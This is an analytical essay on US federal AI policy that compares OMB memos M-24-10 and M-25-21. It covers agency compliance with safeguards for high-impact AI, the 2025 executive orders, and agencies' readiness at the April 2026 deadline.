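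Friedler and Selbst write that 140 of the Justice Department's 240 AI uses were rights- or safety-impacting, whereas OMB counted 124. They worked from a file labelled as a second version, so OMB may have revised the data between the two counts. Their figures for Veterans Affairs, 145 out of 229, match OMB's.

Agencies varied widely in how much of their AI they placed in the two categories. The Department of Health and Human Services reported the most uses, 271, but classified only four as rights- or safety-impacting. Veterans Affairs runs a large hospital system, and a spokesperson told Nextgov that many of its uses were medical devices the Food and Drug Administration had already cleared (*VA accounts for majority of all agencies' safety- and rights-impacting AI*, 2025). The gap may partly reflect differences in the departments' work and partly different readings of "principal basis".

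Most of the systems that agencies did classify this way were not ready by the deadline. In mid-December, the inventory listed 227 uses that needed the safeguards, and OMB had granted extensions to 206 uses, according to the CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024). When deciding on extensions, OMB considered whether switching a system off would interrupt critical services. Agencies most often needed more time to do independent evaluations, deal with new risks and complete impact assessments.

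A month later, the federal chief information officer, Clare Martorana, reported more encouraging figures in *AI in Action* (Martorana, 2025). She wrote that agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of these uses and independent evaluations for more than 70%. Both accounts could be accurate if many systems lacked only one or two practices, or if agencies finished some of the work after applying for extensions. Even so, fewer than half of the rights-impacting uses had an established way to appeal or opt out. OMB replaced the memo in April 2025, before the longest extensions would have expired, so some of these systems may never have had to meet its full requirements.

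Agencies also knew little about some of the products they had bought. Gizmodo's *Federal Agencies Lack Critical Information About Some of Their Riskiest AI Systems* found that agencies reported having no documentation of the data behind the system for at least 25 of the 227 uses, and had no access to the source code for at least 105. Agencies could still test a system indirectly without its source code, so lacking the code did not in itself breach the memo. But it was difficult to do a proper impact assessment without information about the data.

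Friedler and Selbst use the Departments of Veterans Affairs and Justice to show how much compliance varied. Almost all of Veterans Affairs' 145 AI uses had extensions, but its assessments of the rest were thorough. For REACH VET, its suicide-risk model, Veterans Affairs warned that clinicians might rely too heavily on the estimates and that bias could cause care to be allocated unfairly. It also disclosed that the model's performance was getting worse and that an update was under way.

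The Justice Department took no extensions, but it listed "None" under key risks for every system in use that it had to assess. These included biometric systems, whose error rates can differ by race and sex, and ShotSpotter, which listens for gunfire and alerts the police. A study that the department had funded discussed the risks of gunshot detection.

The entries may have been placeholders. The Department of Justice promised on its *AI Inventory* page on 21 January 2025 that information on "risk mitigation strategies" would follow, and it had announced in its compliance plan a new programme for testing rights- and safety-impacting AI in real-world settings. But a department without extensions should have finished its assessments by 1 December, unless it had waived them. Justice had either missed the deadline or, if the entries were its actual conclusions, overlooked well-documented risks.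 Friedler and Selbst concede that by deferring to agencies, the memo's drafters may have left more oversight to future administrations than they intended.

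## The January 2025 rescissions and the replacement memo, M-25-21

Friedler, Haven and Chen had warned in 2023 that the next president could undo EO 14110. President Trump did so on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term, by signing Executive Order 14148, which revoked dozens of Biden's orders. It also revoked Executive Order 14091, a 2023 order on racial equity that contained the definition of algorithmic discrimination used in M-24-10. In *Executive Order 14148* (White House, 2025), Trump argued that diversity, equity and inclusion programmes had corrupted federal institutions by replacing merit with a "preferential hierarchy".

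M-24-10 stayed in force because OMB had issued it under two statutes as well as the order. On 22 January the law firm Wiley Rein advised clients, in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025), to watch whether OMB would revoke or update it. The next day Trump signed a second order, *Executive Order 14179* (White House, 2025), which called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Trump gave OMB 60 days, until 24 March, to revise M-24-10 and its companion memo on contracts, M-24-18. OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21 on 3 April, ten days after the deadline.

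During those weeks, a coalition led by the American Civil Liberties Union sent OMB a letter asking it to keep two parts of the old memo, the AI use case inventories and the notices to people harmed by AI-assisted decisions (ACLU, 2025). OMB kept the inventories and dropped the notices.

### The case for revocation

Supporters of the revocation mostly objected to what EO 14110 did to private companies. According to Route Fifty's *Trump signs AI executive order* (2025), a White House fact sheet called Biden's order "dangerous" and its requirements for AI developers "unnecessarily burdensome". Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump reestablishes AI Wild West with executive order* (2025), said the order's "litany of vague and burdensome" rules had inhibited experimentation. Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation,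 a conservative think tank, said agencies had gained closed-door access to the most powerful models and could press developers to change them before release. Cochrane also thought that aggressive efforts against bias made AI less accurate, and pointed to Google's Gemini, which had generated pictures of black Nazis.

The Gemini episode does show that a crude correction for bias can introduce new errors. But EO 14110 required companies to report test results, not to give officials access to their models. These arguments also have little bearing on M-24-10, which regulated how agencies used AI. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation told the Washington Examiner that companies already have strong reasons to remove bias from their products, because a discriminatory tool embarrasses them. That incentive is probably weaker for a benefits office, because its claimants cannot go elsewhere.

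A better argument against M-24-10 was the burden it put on agencies. Most of the systems that needed its safeguards were not ready by the December 2024 deadline, and the paperwork could presumably delay useful tools as well as harmful ones. Russell Vought, OMB's new director, took up this argument in M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). He told agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements" and described the Chief AI Officer as someone who would "champion" the agency's AI goals.

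### What OMB kept

Friedler and Selbst published their comparison of the two memos in August 2025, four months after OMB issued the second. A complete overhaul would not have surprised them, but they found that most of the structure had survived. In their Brookings article, Friedler and Selbst listed five points of agreement:

- Agencies must identify AI that seriously affects rights or safety, starting from a list of uses that OMB presumes to be in that group.
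- Chief AI Officers and an interagency council oversee the work.
- Agencies may not use such AI until safeguards are in place.
- The safeguards include testing, impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, human oversight and appeals.
- Each agency publishes an inventory of its AI uses.

The texts mostly support them. Vought merged rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into a single category, high-impact AI, but kept the definition of AI and the "principal basis" test. An agency must still "safely discontinue" a high-impact use that lacks the minimum practices. The list of uses presumed to be high-impact now has fifteen groups and still includes medical diagnosis, police use of facial recognition, asylum decisions and federal hiring. It no longer includes election infrastructure or the education uses, such as detecting cheating.

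Their fourth point needs qualifying somewhat, because OMB weakened several of the safeguards it kept. M-24-10 required agencies to consult the communities affected by rights-impacting AI, and Young suggested consulting federal unions as one way to do this. Vought asked agencies only to give users and the public a way to submit feedback "where appropriate", and left unions off the list of suggestions. Friedler, Haven and Chen had specifically praised the unions' role in 2023.

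M-25-21 also made it easier to take a system off the presumed list. The Chief AI Officer previously had to make that decision personally, after a documented risk assessment. Now any "appropriate agency official" can make it and notify the officer in writing. Vought exempted small, short pilot programmes from the minimum practices if the Chief AI Officer approves them.

Other changes are harder to interpret. Friedler and Selbst count about 9,700 words in M-25-21, against 14,700 in M-24-10, and point out that OMB may have cut some passages only to save space. Under M-24-10, an agency that could not measure the benefits of its AI had to show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives. It must now assess the expected benefits "as compared to existing agency processes". Friedler and Selbst think this change may either tidy up the old rule or play it down. In one respect the new wording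 is closer to the Blueprint, which also compared a system with the procedure it would replace, but Vought did not restore the Blueprint's minimum standard of human performance.

### Equity, bias and disparate impact

The first of Friedler and Selbst's two points of disagreement is whether agencies must deal with unequal effects that the law allows. M-24-10 required agencies to reduce disparities that caused "harmful bias" or decreased equity, as well as those that amounted to unlawful discrimination. Friedler and Selbst point out that M-25-21 does not contain the words "equity" or "bias". It still requires agencies to watch for effects that may violate civil rights law and apply "appropriate mitigations", a phrase Friedler and Selbst think is vague enough to let an unwilling official do very little.

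They acknowledge that some of the deleted text was redundant once OMB had merged the two categories, but they read the cuts as deliberate, given the administration's hostility to equity policies elsewhere. That seems right. The AI in Government Act calls for OMB guidance on bias, so OMB is unlikely to have accidentally left the word "bias" out of a memo issued under that statute.

Later in April Trump narrowed the protection further by signing Executive Order 14281, which declared that disparate impact liability "violates our Constitution". An executive order cannot repeal a statute or overrule a court, and Friedler and Selbst say the position plainly misstates current law. But the order directs federal officials on how to read the law they apply. Opponents of the doctrine argue that it pushes organisations to take race into account to equalise results. Disparate impact is often the only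 legal theory that fits algorithms, though, because a model can treat groups unequally through proxies in its data without anyone intending it. Both Friedler and Selbst had published research on this problem about a decade earlier.

In July 2025 the administration released an AI Action Plan and an order on "Preventing Woke AI" in government. Friedler and Selbst describe the order as an attempt to stop agencies buying language models that developers have adjusted to support diversity, equity and inclusion in their answers. Friedler objected to the plan in an entry in Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* (2025). Friedler argued that every AI company decides what its products may generate, and that some of those decisions are poor. Research by Friedler and collaborators had found that OpenAI's moderation system was likely to block television violence, even in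 superhero cartoons. But Friedler thought the government should neither ban nor demand particular content, because those choices were "not for the government to make".

The objection is strongest when a federal contract would change the product for everyone else. It is weaker as a general rule about purchasing, because a customer can reasonably care about what a product generates. In M-24-10, to which Friedler contributed, Young encouraged agencies to write contracts requiring test results on "discriminatory, misleading, inflammatory" outputs. Requiring test results is milder than refusing to buy a model because of its answers, but both use federal money to influence what AI systems produce.

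### A stopped benefit payment under the two memos

The second disagreement is over individual notice. Friedler and Selbst worry that people could lose government services because of an AI fraud finding without knowing enough to contest it. Suppose a federal agency uses a machine-learning model to look for fraud in its disability benefit claims. The model flags a claim, an official accepts the flag without examining the file, and the monthly payments stop. The flag is a principal basis for the decision, so both memos apply.

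| | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test under conditions close to real use, and compare performance across demographic groups | Test before use and plan how to reduce risks; no duty to compare groups |
| Notice | Tell the claimant that AI led to the adverse decision, and how to contact the agency and appeal | No duty |
| Opt-out | No duty if the AI only detects fraud | No duty, though participants in a pilot should have a choice "when possible" |
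| Human review and appeal | Provide them where practicable, or else create another form of human oversight | Provide them "when appropriate" |

The claimant had no right to opt out even under M-24-10. People affected by other kinds of AI lost more, because agencies previously had to offer them a human alternative where practicable. Vought removed that duty, so someone in a pilot may now have more choice than someone subject to a finished system.

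Other law would normally still require the agency to tell the claimant that the payment had stopped, but under M-25-21 it would not have to mention the model. A claimant who appealed might therefore argue about the wrong thing, for example, by sending more medical evidence when the model had confused two people with similar names. The client in the Blueprint's home-care case faced much the same difficulty.

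If the model wrongly flagged people who moved house often, and one ethnic group moved more than others, M-24-10 required the agency to look for the resulting disparity and reduce it. Under M-25-21, the agency might never measure it. Even if it did, an official who followed the president's view of disparate impact could conclude that nothing unlawful needed correcting.

Few people probably received the notices that OMB stopped requiring, because the duty to provide them took effect on 1 December 2024 and lasted four months, and many systems had extensions. Neither memo gave claimants a right they could enforce in court.

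Friedler and Selbst see the loss of notice and opt-outs as part of a move from individual rights towards risk regulation, in which organisations manage a system's dangers as a whole. They compare this with the European Union's AI Act, which also puts safety and fundamental rights into one high-risk category. The comparison is weaker on notice, because the EU law generally requires organisations to tell people when they use high-risk AI in decisions about them.

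### Why so much survived

Friedler and Selbst's main explanation is that the government needed an intermediate instrument for AI, whichever party was in power. The two AI statutes and Trump's own 2020 order also supported the same approach.

In a footnote, Friedler and Selbst concede two more ordinary reasons. First, some of the people were the same. Lynne Parker worked on AI policy at OSTP under Trump, then Biden, then Trump again, and Michael Kratsios, the chief technology officer in Trump's first term, returned as OSTP's director. Second, the administration would have wanted to avoid repeating the work of drafting a memo and taking public comments on it, which the 2020 statute required.

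These ordinary reasons may explain more than a footnote suggests. The need for some common instrument explains why OMB wrote a second memo, but not why it carried over whole sentences from the first. Someone with 60 days to revise a long technical document would naturally start by cutting it. The evidence about staff is less direct, because Parker and Kratsios worked at OSTP, not OMB, which wrote the memo. None of these reasons fully explains why OMB kept the duty to stop using non-compliant AI, which it could easily have deleted. OMB's decision to keep it is the best evidence that the new administration accepted at least part of the policy.

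The title of the Brookings article calls this "bipartisan agreement", which still goes a little far, because the article describes two presidents' instructions to their own agencies, not a deal between the parties in Congress. The Trump administration preferred to stress the differences, and its AI Action Plan credited M-25-21 with "reducing onerous rules" from the Biden years.

### Continuity or rupture

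Another Brookings piece, *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, had reached a similar conclusion in May 2025, that OMB had chosen to reinforce Biden's system rather than dismantle it. But it did not discuss the loss of individual notice and opt-outs or the narrower treatment of discrimination, and omitting these makes continuity easier to find. Friedler and Selbst's version is more persuasive because it includes them.

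Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, took the opposite view. In *Accelerating AI in the US Government*, published by Tech Policy Press, Goodman (2025) wrote that the new administration had all but erased its predecessor's policy. The article is mainly about M-25-22, the companion memo on contracts that OMB issued on the same day. Biden's OMB had tried to use federal purchasing to make testing and risk assessment standard across the AI market, and Goodman saw very little of that ambition in the replacement. Her criticism of M-25-22 is compatible with Friedler and Selbst's reading of M-25-21. The plan to change the wider market largely disappeared, but some of the testing rules that Goodman missed are in M-25-21, and M-25-22 requires contracts to comply with them.

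Kevin Frazier took a position between the two in *New White House AI Policies Introduce Government by AI* (Lawfare, 2025). He argued that Biden had let agencies experiment with AI under procedural safeguards, whereas Trump made its use the default and kept some of the safeguards. Frazier feared that agencies would overuse waivers, as did Clara Langevin of the Federation of American Scientists. Langevin called the new grounds for waivers broader and more permissive than Biden's in *Who Governs Government AI?* (2026). But the two memos state the grounds in the same words, so any increase in waivers would have to come from agencies' attitudes or from weaker supervision.

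Langevin is more convincing about agencies' capacity. M-25-21 leaves agencies to design more of their own procedures, which suits a large department with specialist staff better than a small one. For example, the Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, which supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, was still working out how its AI governance body would operate. However, the problem is older than the memo. Langevin cites a 2023 study that could verify fewer than 40% of the actions required by earlier federal AI policies.

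### The deadline of April 2026

Friedler and Selbst were doubtful about enforcement from the start, writing that the administration's "frequent disregard for written legal requirements" made it unclear how it would carry out even the rules it had drafted itself. Vought gave agencies 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document the minimum practices for high-impact AI or stop using it. This in effect suspended for a year the duty to comply or stop, which had applied since December 2024.

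Agencies had to publish compliance plans by the end of September 2025, but FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) found only about 20. Nine of the roughly two dozen largest agencies had published neither a plan nor the AI strategy that was also due, and two of those nine mentioned the government shutdown in their replies. No agency said it had approved a waiver.

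When the main deadline passed, the trade publication FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done, and the answers varied widely (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). Veterans Affairs had filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 high-impact uses in operation, and had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that fell short. NASA also said it had complied, but its inventory showed that nobody had finished the independent review of its one high-impact system. The State Department gave no information about appeals for either of its two high-impact systems.

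Some agencies instead reclassified systems as no longer high-impact. The Department of Energy did this for two Microsoft office assistants at a national laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it for a records management system. These decisions may well be correct, since an assistant that helps staff draft documents is rarely a principal basis for a decision about anyone. But reclassifying a system also removes the duty to apply the safeguards, so the timing deserves scrutiny.

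The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security had neither posted an updated inventory nor replied to FedScoop. They may still have had the safeguards, because M-25-21 required them to document the practices and be ready to report to OMB, which they could have done privately. Homeland Security had also been partly shut down for more than 50 days. Darrell West of Brookings did not accept that as an excuse, because agencies had known the deadline for a year. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, added that agencies had been working on similar requirements since March 2024.

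The doubts about enforcement were therefore partly justified. The rule led some agencies to switch systems off, and M-25-21 was still in force when the deadline passed. But the public had the least information about two departments whose AI can do the most damage to individual rights. The Justice Department had listed "None" as the key risks of its systems in 2024 and now had no update. Homeland Security was using Mobile Fortify, an app that agents use to photograph people and check their identity against a biometric database, and had not shown publicly that it met the minimum practices.
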